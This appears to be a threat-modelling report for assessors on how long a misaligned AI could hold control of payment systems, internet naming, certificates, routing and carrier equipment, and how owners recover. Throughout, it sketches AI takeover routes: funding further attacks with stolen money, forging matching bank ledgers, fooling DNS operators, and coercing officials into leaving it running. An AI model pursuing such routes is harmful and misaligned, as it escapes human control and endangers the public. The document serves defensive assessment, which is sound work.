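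Stolen money would still be useful to a misaligned AI after it lost access to the payment system. GPT-6.2 Astra used $168 of computing to take over AISI's hardest simulated network, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 such attempts. The AI could also hire people who didn't know what they were working for. But it would need sellers willing to take the money, and investigators could trace payments to them. Unlike North Korea, which has its own territory and officials to help it spend what it steals, an AI would depend on middlemen, who could cheat it or be arrested. An assessor should treat a large theft as funding for the AI's next attack on other systems, and estimate how much of the money authorities could freeze in the first day.

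### Courts and central banks as an override

Entries in a bank's computer are valuable because courts will enforce the debts they record. An intruder who credits itself with $1 billion has only falsified the evidence of a debt, and a judge who learns of the fraud can refuse to enforce that debt. Courts and central banks can therefore override false entries without controlling the captured computers.

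The mildest power is to suspend deadlines, so that a computer failure doesn't make banks default. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Wholesale Services Extension Guidelines* allow a bank with a significant operating problem to request a longer Fedwire day. After the T2 outage, ESMA issued a statement on how to treat the automatic fines for late trades.

Central banks can also lend a bank money to cover incoming payments that are delayed. In November 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to pass on securities it had bought for customers, so it wasn't paid for them. The New York Fed lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the bank repaid the loan after fixing the fault.

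If a repair needs more time, the government can close the banks. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest such a bank holiday as a response to attacks that damage systems or data. The best-known precedent is from March 1933, when President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States during a banking panic. Sound banks began to reopen a week later. A closure would also stop an intruder from moving more money through those banks.

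Courts can then freeze accounts and order banks to reverse false entries or repay stolen money. They can also recognise a reconstructed ledger. After the 1906 earthquake and fire destroyed most of San Francisco's land records, California passed a law that let owners prove their title in court, and the judgment replaced the lost record and bound everyone else. A government could do something similar for bank accounts, using customers' statements, other banks' records and protected backups. Through a scheme called Sheltered Harbor, many American banks already store a daily copy of their account data in a common format, so that another bank could give customers access to their accounts if their own bank failed.

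### Where the legal override stops working

Courts can decide who owns the money, and judges and officials can revoke an intruder's authority in an afternoon, but people may still be unable to pay for anything until engineers have rebuilt the system. The emergency channel used in 2025 handled a few dozen payments on a day when T2 would normally settle more than 400,000.

Disputed records would slow recovery further. Suppose a bank's records conflict with its customers' evidence for 50,000 accounts, and staff can resolve 500 cases a day. Resolving them all would take 100 working days, even if nobody appealed. An AI that had corrupted the records might also produce convincing false statements to support its version, or file thousands of false claims. The bank could reduce the harm by releasing the undisputed part of each balance immediately. Some recipients of stolen money would be innocent,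 such as a family that had sold its house to the thief, and courts wouldn't necessarily make them return the money.

National authority also ends at the border. In 2019, Bangladesh Bank filed suit in New York against the Philippine bank that had received its money, and five years later the New York courts were still deciding which claims could go ahead. A foreign court may refuse to accept another country's reconstructed ledger, especially if accepting it would cost local creditors money. Governments that already use financial networks against one another might suspect that a reversal was politically motivated. CLS is especially exposed to such disputes because each trade it settles involves payments in two currencies, often under two central banks.

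### Applying the five tests

The answers depend more on what the intruder does than on which payment system it has captured. These are judgements based on the cases above:

| Test | Payments stopped | Money stolen | Records corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Minutes, though the cause may take hours to find | Hours to days | Possibly months |
| Override | Hours to extend deadlines or lend money | Hours to freeze a local bank account, years in foreign courts, and little chance with most cryptocurrency | Days to close the system, perhaps years to settle every claim |
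| Rebuild | 40 minutes to ten hours after an accident | Short if the intruder took money and changed nothing else | Unknown, because no public case is comparable |
| Substitution | Emergency channels carry a tiny share | Rarely needed, because payments continue | Needed until the owners trust the records |
| Spread | Mainly through shared software and suppliers | The money can buy new footholds elsewhere | False balances reach other banks but leave no foothold there |

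The notice test raises the most concern about corrupted records. Eisenbach and colleagues cite IBM data from 2020 showing that financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach. That average covers all kinds of breaches, so it doesn't show how long a false balance would go undetected. An unannounced trial with false balances in a few test accounts would give a better estimate.

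Substitutes for large-payment systems are weak. If CHIPS failed, its members could send the full amounts over Fedwire, but Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the extra payments would average three times the members' daily reserves. Switching to another bank may not help if both rely on the same cloud provider. People have managed without banks for months, however. When a labour dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people kept writing cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened, and shopkeepers and publicans who knew their customers decided whose to accept. It would be much harder to rely on that kind of trust for payments between strangers, online purchases or a $50 million invoice.

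Official assessments contain little about how long an AI intruder could keep control. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, listed cyber risk among the ways AI could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that AI could help both attackers and defenders. Both assessments predate the models that took over AISI's simulated networks, so Haigh's warning about analyses from 2025 or earlier applies to them. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Baker and Lee, 2026) uses data on thousands of financial and technology firms to build an index of how vulnerable the US financial system is to cyberattacks. Such an index can help regulators decide when to be on guard, but it doesn't measure how quickly they could remove an intruder.

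Today's agents could probably rob a poorly protected bank or cryptocurrency exchange, and might stop one bank's payments for a day or more. The central bank could keep the other banks supplied with money in the meantime. An agent with state-level abilities might corrupt a large bank's records for months before anyone noticed. It would probably lose control within days of discovery, when the authorities closed the bank's systems and refused to honour suspect entries. Customers, however, could wait months or years for a final decision about their money.

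A superhuman agent might falsify the records of the central bank and many commercial banks so that they all matched. The authorities could shut the system down and declare its entries invalid, which would leave the agent with no money in the system to control. The authorities would then have to reconstruct millions of balances from paper, offline copies and whatever customers could prove, while people relied on cash and on credit from those who trusted them.

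## Assessing internet naming, certificates and routing

When a customer of a German bank types the bank's web address, which ends in .de, the browser has to find the right computer and check that it belongs to the bank:

1. The browser asks a resolver, a computer that looks up names for its users. Internet providers and employers run resolvers, and Google and Cloudflare run large ones that anybody can use.
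2. The resolver asks a root server which computers handle names ending in .de.
3. It asks one of those computers, run by the .de registry, DENIC, which computers answer for the bank's name.
4. It asks the bank's own name server, which gives the website's numerical address.
5. The browser sends a request to that address. Routers pass it from network to network, relying on what each network tells its neighbours about the addresses it can reach.
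6. The website sends back a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to the bank's name. The browser accepts it if a certificate authority on the browser's list signed it and the website can prove that it holds the key.

No single organisation runs all these layers:

| Layer | Who controls it | How soon a change takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | ICANN approves changes, the American company Verisign publishes them, and 12 organisations run the servers | Up to about two days |
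| Registry | One operator for each ending, such as DENIC for .de | Commonly up to a day or two |
| A site's own records | The site's owner, or a company it hires | Minutes to a day |
| Routing | Tens of thousands of networks, each announcing its own addresses | Seconds to minutes |
| Certificates | Authorities issue them, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust | At once for a new certificate, days to withdraw trust |

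The delays in naming come from caching. A resolver reuses each answer for a period set by whoever published it before asking again. Suppose every resolver keeps the root's answer about .de for 48 hours, and the saved copies are evenly spread in age. If an intruder publishes a false answer and the owners correct it three hours later, only about 3/48 of resolvers, or 6%, will have fetched the false one. But those resolvers could keep using it for a day or more after the correction, unless their operators clear it by hand.

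### The root zone and the key ceremonies

The root zone is a file that lists fewer than 1,500 domain endings, such as .com and .de, and the computers that handle each one. The 12 organisations that serve it include universities, US government agencies and non-profit bodies in Europe and Japan. They run well over 1,500 machines around the world, so losing a few hundred would make little difference to users. However, every machine copies the same file, so if the original were false, the copies would be too.

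Since 2010, the root zone has used a system called DNSSEC, whose digital signatures let resolvers detect forged answers. Verisign signs the list of endings with one key. A second key, the key signing key (here called the root key), signs only the list of Verisign's current keys. Resolvers that check signatures hold the public half of the root key and use it to verify everything below. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) points out that there is nothing above this key to verify it.

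ICANN's technical arm, IANA, keeps the secret half of the root zone's key-signing key (KSK) in tamper-resistant devices at guarded sites in the United States and uses it at a ceremony about four times a year. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends IANA the keys it will need for the next calendar quarter (CircleID, 2023). IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers, none of whom may work for ICANN or Verisign, to activate a device. If the devices fail, five of seven other outsiders must bring their shares of a recovery key. No signature may last more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead.

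Under IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, a key ceremony needs at least about 13 people, including an outside auditor, a witness who records any departure from the script and two people who open the safes. Members of the public can watch. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the outside officers describes checking seals and serial numbers and holding a physical key to one of the inner boxes.

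An AI that had taken over every computer in ICANN's offices would still need the people and hardware in the key ceremony to use the root key. But the ceremony protects the list of keys and doesn't check the root zone, the file that lists top-level domains, which Verisign updates and signs between ceremonies. An assessor should spend at least as much time on how ICANN and Verisign approve changes to that file as on the ceremony.

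### The change of root key in October 2026

IANA created a replacement root key in 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's registry, reports that ICANN said four days later that the change had gone as planned. ICANN was assessing reports of trouble on some systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* gives two examples. One administrator reported that older mail servers couldn't look up signed names, which delayed email, and the owner of a home router found that it had only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

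Before the change, measurements disagreed widely. Up to 90% of the resolvers that reported their keys had adopted the new key by March 2025, but a test of users in April 2026 put the share below 20%. APNIC, which ran the test, called the result improbable and listed several sources of error. The quiet changeover suggests that APNIC was right to doubt it.

ICANN is changing the root key for only the second time. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, note that ICANN postponed the first change by a year, to October 2018, because it couldn't interpret the signals from resolvers. The current change will have taken more than two years, which is much too slow for an emergency. A few operators may never act. In March 2025, about 0.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the original root key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

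### What a captured root could do

Somebody who controlled the DNS root could remove a country's top-level domain or send everyone who used it to false servers. But an intruder would need to keep control for more than a month before resolvers trusted a false root key, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The delay comes from a standard, *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007), which requires resolvers to watch a new key for at least 30 days before relying on it.

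That waiting period applies only to new keys. If an intruder stole the existing root key, or got a false entry signed through the normal process, resolvers would accept the resulting signatures immediately.

Under StJohns's standard, owners can recover from a stolen key if they have another that resolvers already trust. If thieves have all the trusted keys, every operator has to update its resolvers by hand. Resolvers will trust two root keys until January 2027, though IANA looks after both. They will then trust only one until ICANN introduces the next, so if that key were stolen, every operator would have to update by hand.

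Resolver operators have an override that doesn't depend on ICANN, because under the standard, accepting a key is "wholly the decision of the resolver owner". They could load a copy of the root zone saved before the intrusion. The root zone changes little from day to day, so a week-old copy would work for nearly every website. Its signatures would expire within about two weeks, and operators would then have to stop checking signatures or install a new key.

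Operators have done something similar for one country. On 5 May 2026, DENIC mistakenly published bad signatures for .de during a routine key change. Its monitoring tools raised three alerts, but nobody acted on them in time, and the outage lasted about three hours, according to webhosting.today (2026). People whose resolvers didn't check signatures noticed nothing. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, in *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, write that Cloudflare reduced the effect on its own users because its resolver kept giving out expired saved answers. At 22:17, 2 hours and 47 minutes after the fault began, Cloudflare set the resolver to stop checking .de signatures. They write that operators around the world made similar exceptions "within an hour".

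Cloudflare turned off signature checks for .de names when nobody was resisting, but doing so would be a poor response to an intruder. Neuteboom and colleagues acknowledge that it left those names open to forgery, a risk Cloudflare accepted because the failure was public and its cause was known. An intruder might break a registry's signatures on purpose to get operators to stop checking them. An assessor should ask resolver operators what evidence they would want before making such an exception.

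A captured DNS root could probably cause serious trouble for a few hours, or for up to about two days where resolvers had saved false answers. The largest operators would probably have stopped following it by then.

### DigiNotar and the withdrawal of trust

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also served the Dutch government. An intruder was active in its network by June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* puts the number of known false certificates at 531. Somebody used one of them to impersonate Google's websites to people in Iran. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that this certificate was in use from 4 August until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August, and that checks on it came from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them Iranian.

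DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion on 19 July but told nobody outside the company. It had passed an independent audit every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The intruder controlled all eight certificate servers and altered their logs, so DigiNotar could not list all the false certificates and cancel each one.

Within days of the exposure, browser makers began updating their browsers to reject everything DigiNotar had signed, so they didn't need a list of the false certificates. The Dutch government also withdrew its trust, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by the end of September. The intruder had roughly ten weeks of hidden access, but lost the use of the false certificates soon after the browser makers learned of them.

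The override was slower in the Netherlands, where people needed DigiNotar most. The Dutch government asked Microsoft to delay its update there for a week so that government online services had time to replace their DigiNotar certificates. The problem would be far worse with Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that serves hundreds of millions of websites. Browser makers would be very reluctant to reject all its certificates overnight.

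Two changes since 2011 make a false certificate less useful. The makers of the main browsers now expect authorities to record certificates in public logs, so a bank that watches the logs can find a false one within hours. Certificates issued since March 2026 also last at most 200 days, and the industry has agreed to cut this to 47 days by 2029, so a false certificate that nobody finds will expire fairly soon.

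### Hijacked names, a flood and a false routing record

Certificate authorities normally issue a certificate to anyone who can show control of a domain name, so somebody who hijacks a name can often get a genuine certificate for it. Attackers in a campaign that Cisco's security researchers named Sea Turtle did this repeatedly between January 2017 and early 2019. They broke into registries and other companies that manage names, then redirected the names of selected organisations for minutes to days at a time to collect passwords. Cisco counted at least 40 victims in 13 countries, mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, including foreign ministries and energy companies.

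In January 2019 the US government gave its agencies ten working days to check their naming records and change the passwords that controlled them. This protected the agencies but didn't stop the group. Greece's registry announced in April that intruders had got in, and Cisco saw signs that the group still had access at least five days later. Though short, this is the clearest sign in these naming cases of an intruder staying on after the owners knew. The campaign has no public end date, partly because the stolen passwords gave the group ways into victims' own networks.

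In October 2016, attackers used hijacked cameras and other household devices to flood Dyn, a company that handled domain name lookups for Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many other sites. Users in the United States and Europe had trouble reaching these sites on and off for most of a day, until Dyn filtered out the malicious traffic. The attackers never controlled Dyn's systems, so they had no leverage once the flood stopped.

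In January 2024 somebody used a stolen login to get into Orange Spain's account at RIPE NCC, which keeps the records of internet addresses for Europe and neighbouring regions. The intruder changed the records of which network may announce Orange's addresses. Other networks voluntarily check these records to guard against hijacks, so many began to reject Orange's genuine routes. Customers lost much of their service for three to four hours, until Orange recovered the account and corrected the records. The intruder gained some publicity on social media. RIPE NCC later required two-factor authentication for all such accounts.

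Routing mistakes tend to be brief for the same reason that they spread quickly. In 2008, Pakistan's main telecoms company accidentally drew in YouTube's traffic from around the world. The network connecting the company to the rest of the internet cut off the false route after about two hours.

### Salt Typhoon and the carriers' own equipment

Telephone and internet carriers own the routers that carry traffic, and nobody else can easily override those routers. Salt Typhoon, a group that the US government attributes to China, shows what an intruder can gain by breaking into carriers. In December 2024 the White House said the group had broken into at least nine American carriers, in a campaign that had probably been under way for one to two years. The group had taken the call records of a large number of people, listened to the calls of a much smaller number, mostly people in government and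 politics, and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

The carriers and the government had known about the intrusion for months by then, but a senior CISA official said that month that he couldn't be certain the intruders had gone. A few weeks later, AT&T and Verizon announced that their networks were clear, though Senator Maria Cantwell later complained that both had withheld the outside assessments that might have confirmed it.

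Agencies from 13 countries published the most detailed official account, a joint advisory, in August 2025. They traced the activity to at least 2021 and described routers that the intruders had altered so they could return. The agencies advised owners to find out how far the intruders had spread before visibly removing anything, because a partial clean-up could alert the intruders. The advisory gave no date by which the intruders had left. The FBI said the same month that the group had hit at least 200 American organisations and been active in 80 countries.

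The group had lasting control of at least some routers, since it still had access months after the owners started trying to remove it. It stole secrets from the known victims, but nobody has reported that it cut off service or made demands. Carriers face the same dilemma as cloud providers, because they can't rebuild thousands of routers at once without cutting off their own customers. Many also have old equipment from several makers.

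### Applying the five tests

These judgements treat carriers' equipment separately, because the answers differ so much:

| Test | Names | Certificates | Routes between networks | Carriers' equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Minutes for an outage, perhaps months for brief redirections | Hours if the site's owner watches the logs, weeks if not | Usually minutes | A year or more |
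| Override | Hours, by registries or resolver operators | Days, by browser makers | Hours, by neighbouring networks or address registries | Only the carrier's own staff |
| Rebuild | Days to weeks for a registry | Weeks, if the authority survives | Hours to correct the records | Many months |
| Substitution | A site can add a second name server company, but can't quickly change its name | A site can usually get a new certificate the same day | Most large networks have several neighbours | Encrypted calls and messages protect privacy, but people still need a carrier |
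| Spread | Through stolen passwords | Through stolen passwords | Through stolen passwords | Through connections between carriers |

Today's agents could probably hijack the domain names of organisations with poorly protected accounts, but the owners would regain most of them within hours or days. An agent with state-level abilities might intercept selected traffic for two years, as Sea Turtle did, and could stay in carriers' equipment for longer. If it openly used a registry or the DNS root, it would probably lose that access within days.

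### How far voluntary agreement helps recovery

The root is central because resolver operators choose to follow it, and a certificate authority matters only while browser makers accept its signatures. If an intruder captures either one, those operators and browser makers can still choose to stop relying on it, so the top of the naming system is easier to recover than its position suggests. The same choice limits even legitimate authority over the root. ICANN refused Ukraine's 2022 request to remove Russia's .ru ending, but if it had agreed, Russian operators could have kept the old entry.

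Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla determine which certificates nearly all browsers accept, and a great many people use the large public resolvers. This concentration speeds up recovery, since a few engineers can protect most users in an afternoon. It also makes these companies more valuable targets, because an intruder who controlled a major browser's update channel could decide which authorities its users trusted.

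Operators also have to agree on the facts. During the .de failure they compared notes in a chat room run by DNS-OARC, an association of people who operate naming systems. A superhuman agent might fill such places with convincing false reports, or impersonate ICANN and announce a false replacement key. Some operators would believe it, and users in different countries could get different answers for the same name for weeks. Operators who know one another would be harder to fool, as long as they could still reach each other by phone. Facebook's engineers found in 2021 that a naming and routing failure can disable the tools needed to fix it. Voluntary agreement also can't stop a government from ordering its carriers to shut down the internet.

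### What interception would leave behind

Correcting a naming record doesn't cancel stolen passwords. Similarly, removing Midnight Blizzard from Microsoft's mailboxes didn't cancel the secrets it had read there. ENISA warned after DigiNotar that false certificates could be used to intercept private email and make fraudulent banking transactions. Suppose the impostor had collected one password from each of the 300,000 Iranian addresses, and 99% of those people had changed their passwords afterwards. The impostor could still have accessed about 3,000 accounts after DigiNotar closed.

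This remaining access is in the accounts of the people who were redirected, so neither the registry nor the certificate authority can remove it. A misaligned AI would gain most by intercepting the traffic of a few useful people, such as the administrators of a cloud provider or an electricity company, for an hour and then undoing the change. It's possible that nobody would notice, and if someone did, the clean-up would depend on records showing when the interception began.

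## Checking that recovery does not depend on the captured system

An owner can pass the override and rebuild tests on paper and still fail to recover, because the recovery tools run on the system the owner has lost. Engineers call this a circular dependency, in which neither of two things can start until the other is working. Owners rarely notice these dependencies while everything is running.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

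On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a routine command to measure spare capacity on the company's backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres instead, and a tool that should have blocked it failed because of a bug. Facebook's name servers withdraw their own addresses when they can't reach a data centre (Facebook, 2021). They all did this at once, so nobody could find Facebook even though the name servers still worked.

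The engineers couldn't reach the equipment over either the normal network or the separate emergency network, and the DNS failure broke many of the internal tools they would have used to find the fault. The ISP Column (2021) quotes an employee who told NBC News that everyone was "just sort of standing around" and couldn't open even other companies' tools. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but its own security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to alter even with physical access.

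*How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) reports that the outage lasted about six hours. Nobody gained anything from it, and it ended after on-site engineers reconnected the backbone. An intruder who deliberately caused the same failure would have been unopposed for most of that time.

Facebook's emergency network failed along with its main one, so an assessor can't assume that a second route is independent just because it exists. The security at the doors was a smaller problem because it only delayed the engineers. If the lost network had been the guards' only way to check who the engineers were, the engineers would have been stuck outside until somebody broke the rules.

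Customers can have the same problem with a supplier. Kerravala notes in *Six days, six outages* (2026) that Microsoft's November 2026 outage also took down Defender and Intune, which many companies use to protect and manage their computers.

### Tracing what recovery needs

An assessor can find most loops with a list and some persistent questions:

1. List everything the staff would use to recover, including logins, communications, building access, backups, people and power.
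2. Ask what each item needs, and then what those things need, until the answer is something that works alone, such as a battery, a printed plan or a metal key.
3. Cross out everything that an intruder could stop, falsify or direct from the captured point.
4. Tick the remaining items that work alone. Then tick any item whose needs all have ticks, and repeat until there is nothing more to tick.

The owners could restart in the order of the ticks. They can't recover an unticked item until they find another route to it.

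The dependency is often indirect. A backup may be safe in a vault while the password that unlocks it is in a password manager that needs the company's login service. The list of staff phone numbers may be on an internal website. A generator may have fuel for two days, but the fuel company may take orders only through an app. An assessor should not count on lucky accidents like the power cut that saved Maersk's login directory.

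Written plans also go out of date, so it helps to test automatically for circular dependencies. Meta (2026), Facebook's parent company, describes the core services needed to start all the others in a region, which is a group of neighbouring data centres. Meta tests new versions of these core services for circular dependencies before using them. It also keeps a recovery kit that can start the core services if a circular dependency gets through.

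Meta found a related fault, which it calls the boomerang problem. A shutdown signal also stopped the services managing the shutdown, so other programs never received the signal and kept running. Meta fixed this by letting the core services ignore power-related shutdown signals. A cloud provider's plan to freeze its control plane could have the same fault if the freeze disabled the tool carrying it out.

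### A dependency table for a grid, telecoms and logins

Suppose a whole region loses power. The grid's operators need telecoms to coordinate a black start, and they need a login service to log in to their control computers. The telecoms company needs mains power once its batteries and generators run out, and its engineers use the same login service. The login service's staff work beside its servers, so it needs only power.

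| System | Needs before it can restart | Needs if the grid has its own radio link | Needs if the grid also has an offline credential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | Telecoms and login service | Login service | Neither |
| Telecoms | Grid and login service | Grid and login service | Grid and login service |
| Login service | Grid | Grid | Grid |

Without any additions, none of the grid, the telecoms network and the login service can start. If the login service were still running on a generator, a radio link between the control room and the first few power stations would be enough. The operators could restart the grid, which would then power the telecoms network. But if the login service is also down, it and the grid still each need the other to start.

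An offline credential, such as a password in a sealed envelope, breaks that second loop because the control computers accept it without consulting the login service. The operators can then start the grid, the grid can power the login service, and the telecoms company can restart last. If only the login service had failed, the credential would be enough without the radio link.

This order works after an accident, but not if an AI has captured the login service. Restoring the power would then also restore the AI's control, and the telecoms engineers would be logging in through the compromised service. To avoid that, they would need their own offline credential or would have to wait for a clean rebuild of the service. An assessor should therefore trace what each recovery step depends on twice, first assuming the captured system is missing and then assuming it is hostile.

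Reserves can hide a circular dependency until they run out. A telecoms company with eight hours of battery power can operate without the grid on the first afternoon of a blackout, but not the next morning. Some customers in the Iberian blackout waited about 17 hours for power, so eight-hour batteries would have run out before the operators had finished restoring it.

### What grid and financial exercises have found

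The mutual dependence of power and telecoms has come up repeatedly in GridEx, an exercise that North America's grid reliability body, NERC, holds every two years. In 2021, utility executives discussed a scenario in which coordinated cyber and physical attacks hit the grid while landline and mobile phones failed widely. Utility Dive reports the conclusion that a loss of communications would essentially halt power restoration. An expert quoted by HSToday suggested cloud-based systems or private fibre-optic cables as alternatives. A cloud-based system may itself need public telecoms, mains power and a login service, so operators using one could still need working power and telecoms to restore the grid.

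Executives in the 2023 GridEx exercise recommended exploring ways to keep voice and data links working. The latest exercise, GridEx VIII, took place on 18–20 November 2025. More than 370 organisations took part, including telecoms companies, which was 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. For two days, participants responded from their own workplaces to simulated cyber and physical attacks, and executives then held a discussion. According to the SANS Institute, one aim was to document the main communications and three levels of fallback, and to find where they needed strengthening. NERC published its lessons and recommendations in March 2026. The problem has been on the agenda since at least 2023, which suggests that it is expensive or awkward to fix.

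GridEx tests decisions and contacts between organisations, but nobody has to restart a real power line. A smaller American exercise, Liberty Eclipse, comes closer. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes a five-day event attended by more than 300 people on an island with its own grid and communications. Three teams from utilities used their normal work tools to defend live substations against continuous attacks, which ranged from clumsy attempts to hidden intrusions meant to affect the equipment.

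The exercise is good practice against an opponent who keeps interfering. But participants know the dates in advance and defend equipment laid out to resemble their own, so it can't reveal an undocumented loop in a utility's real network. Huffman gives no recovery times.

In *SIMEX 24*, the UK's financial authorities rehearsed an infrastructure failure so serious that the financial sector would have to shut down completely and restart (Bank of England, 2024). Similar exercises took place in 2018 and 2022 (Taylor Wessing, 2024). The 2022 exercise involved 50 regulated firms over two days (FStech, *Bank of England tests UK’s resilience to major disruption*).

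The 2018 exercise has the fullest public findings. Markets Media reports that 29 of the most important firms and market operators faced a simulated cyberattack on the sector, and that they had room to improve how they coordinated day-to-day operations during an attack. Participants later worked through a long outage at a globally important bank, according to the Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise*.

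A separate Bank of England test in 2024 asked firms how they would handle a severe cyber incident. According to Regulation Tomorrow's (2025) summary of the findings, customers may be unable to move large payments to another provider because the services are complex and often custom-made. A bank in that position depends on its supplier's recovery, so it should ask the supplier for evidence of a full restart.

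### What makes a recovery drill convincing

A convincing drill restores the whole service from offline copies while the normal network, login service and management tools are disconnected. Restoring one program at a time can hide a circular dependency because the other programs are still running. Meta had practised losing parts of a data centre for years, but still found weaknesses when it planned for the loss of a whole region, which is typically 50 to 60 times larger.

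Staff should also run the equipment by hand while someone times each task. Facebook similarly set a time limit for every manual and automated task in its early drills, according to Techworm. The slowest task that other work depends on matters more than the average. For example, crews who can close breakers in ten minutes may first have to wait three hours for the key.

The people being tested shouldn't know when the drill will start. Staff who expect a drill tend to charge the radios, print the phone list and stay logged in, which may hide the circular dependencies an assessor wants to find. Facebook (now Meta) began live tests on working days in 2014, according to CIO Dive, and switched off an entire data centre for a day that year. It now cuts the power to whole regions without preparing them first. It worked up to this by testing regions not yet in use, then replicas of working regions,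 then its smallest working regions.

A grid operator could test its staff without blacking out a city by running an unannounced drill in a spare control room, or by disconnecting one substation's remote controls when demand is low, with a safety team ready to stop the test.

Even demanding drills can leave out a major failure. Facebook had never rehearsed losing its entire backbone before it happened in October 2021. Its drills did help with the last stage of the recovery, because engineers knew that turning everything on at once could cause new crashes. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems.

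### How often operators have to test

Regulators set a minimum for recovery testing, but their rules don't show how many operators could pass a harder test. NERC's standard for recovering grid computers requires owners of the more important systems to test their recovery plans at least every 15 months, but a tabletop discussion is enough. Control centres in the highest category must also carry out a practical exercise at least every three years, in an environment that resembles the real one, but the owner can choose the date. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to test their recovery plans at least once a year.

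An operator could therefore comply with the grid rule for years without starting its real control system from nothing. An assessor should ask for the date of the last full restore, how long it took and which services kept running during it.

### The cost and risk of independent routes

The main objection to independent recovery routes is that they cost money every year and give intruders new ways in. Daily Energy Insider reports that extra links between control centres were among the most expensive recommendations from the 2023 GridEx exercise. An emergency password that bypasses the login service also bypasses its checks, so a thief may need nothing else to get in. Recovery systems can also cause accidents. On 13 November 2026, an outage at the business software company Workday affected more than 10,000 companies. Kerravala attributes it to an unintended connection between Workday's disaster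 recovery systems and its working databases.

Facebook's security measures slowed the repair of its outage, but the company considers better protection every day worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That tradeoff is reasonable for a social network. A hospital or power grid has much more to lose from each extra hour of downtime, and a misaligned AI could cause the rare failure deliberately.

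Owners can avoid much of the cost and risk by giving the emergency route very few functions. Daily Energy Insider also mentions a cheaper backup that would carry only limited data between control centres. Operators can coordinate a black start by voice radio, which gives an intruder no way to open a breaker, although the intruder might jam it or imitate a colleague's voice. Owners can split an emergency password between two safes, set an alarm to sound when anyone uses it, and change it after each use.

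Keeping a recovery route unplugged protects it only while it stays unplugged. If staff connect it for 12 hours of drills a year, an intruder can attack it for about 0.1% of the year, but staff will also connect it during a real recovery, when the intruder is most likely to be looking for a way back in.

There is a strong case for voice radios, printed plans and sealed passwords, because they are cheap and an intruder gains little from most of them. A complete second control network is harder to justify. It costs far more and needs the same constant protection as the first, and if it uses the same software, one flaw could let an AI take over both. An owner who builds one should have a test team try to break in through it during a recovery drill, while staff are using it.

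## Judging whether repeated or threatened outages add up to lasting leverage

The owners of most of the systems examined so far could probably end an intruder's control within days or weeks of discovering it. A misaligned AI could still benefit from such brief control if it could regain it the next month, or if fear of another outage made people do what it wanted. The attackers who cut off power in Ukraine for six hours in 2015 got nothing in return. The attack would have been worth far more to them if they could have repeated it every evening and had offered to stop in exchange for something they wanted.

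### What a coercive threat needs

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by force from using the power to hurt people to make them hand it over. A burglar can empty a safe without the owner's cooperation, but a kidnapper needs the family to cooperate. The family will pay only if they believe that he will harm the hostage if they refuse, believe that he will release the hostage if they pay, and have no better option, such as a rescue. People often forget the second condition, but a family that expects him to harm the hostage either way has no reason to pay.

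The same conditions would apply to an AI that threatened a power grid. The rebuild and substitution tests largely determine whether the third is met, because a country that can restore its power in six hours may choose to endure the outage rather than give in.

Schelling also distinguished compellence, which makes the target do something, from deterrence, which makes it hold back. He thought compellence was usually harder, partly because the target has to give in visibly. Most research on cyber coercion, including *Coercion and Cyberspace* (Gomez, 2018), is about compellence by states. An AI that wanted people to leave it running would be trying to deter them. Officials could comply by doing nothing, and might never have to admit they had given in. The poor record of cyber compellence is therefore weaker evidence that this kind of threat would fail.

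### Why threats based on hidden access are hard to believe

Borghard and Lonergan (2017), in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, list four requirements for coercion: a clearly communicated threat, worse consequences for refusing than for complying, credibility, and reassurance. They conclude that cyber attacks alone have limited coercive power but help a state that can also apply other pressure.

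Hackers have particular trouble making threats credible because revealing a capability can destroy it, whereas an army can parade its tanks without weakening them. An intruder who claims only that it could black out a city may be bluffing, but if it names the substation and the flaw, engineers can fix the flaw before the deadline. Borghard and Lonergan add in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that an attacker may not have the capability when it wants it, and that the effects are uncertain.

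Jensen, Valeriano and Maness reviewed how states used cyber operations against one another between 2000 and 2014. According to the IT Law Wiki's summary, they found that disruption and espionage did not visibly change the target's behaviour in the near term. Concessions were rare and usually followed American operations, often ones that degraded the target's systems.

Sharp (2017), in *On Cyber Coercion*, looks for lessons in the attack on the film studio Sony Pictures, which the US government blames on North Korea. In late 2014 hackers wiped the studio's computers, published its files and demanded that it withdraw a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Sony cancelled the release on 17 December, only after the hackers had threatened violence against cinemas, and reversed its decision six days later.

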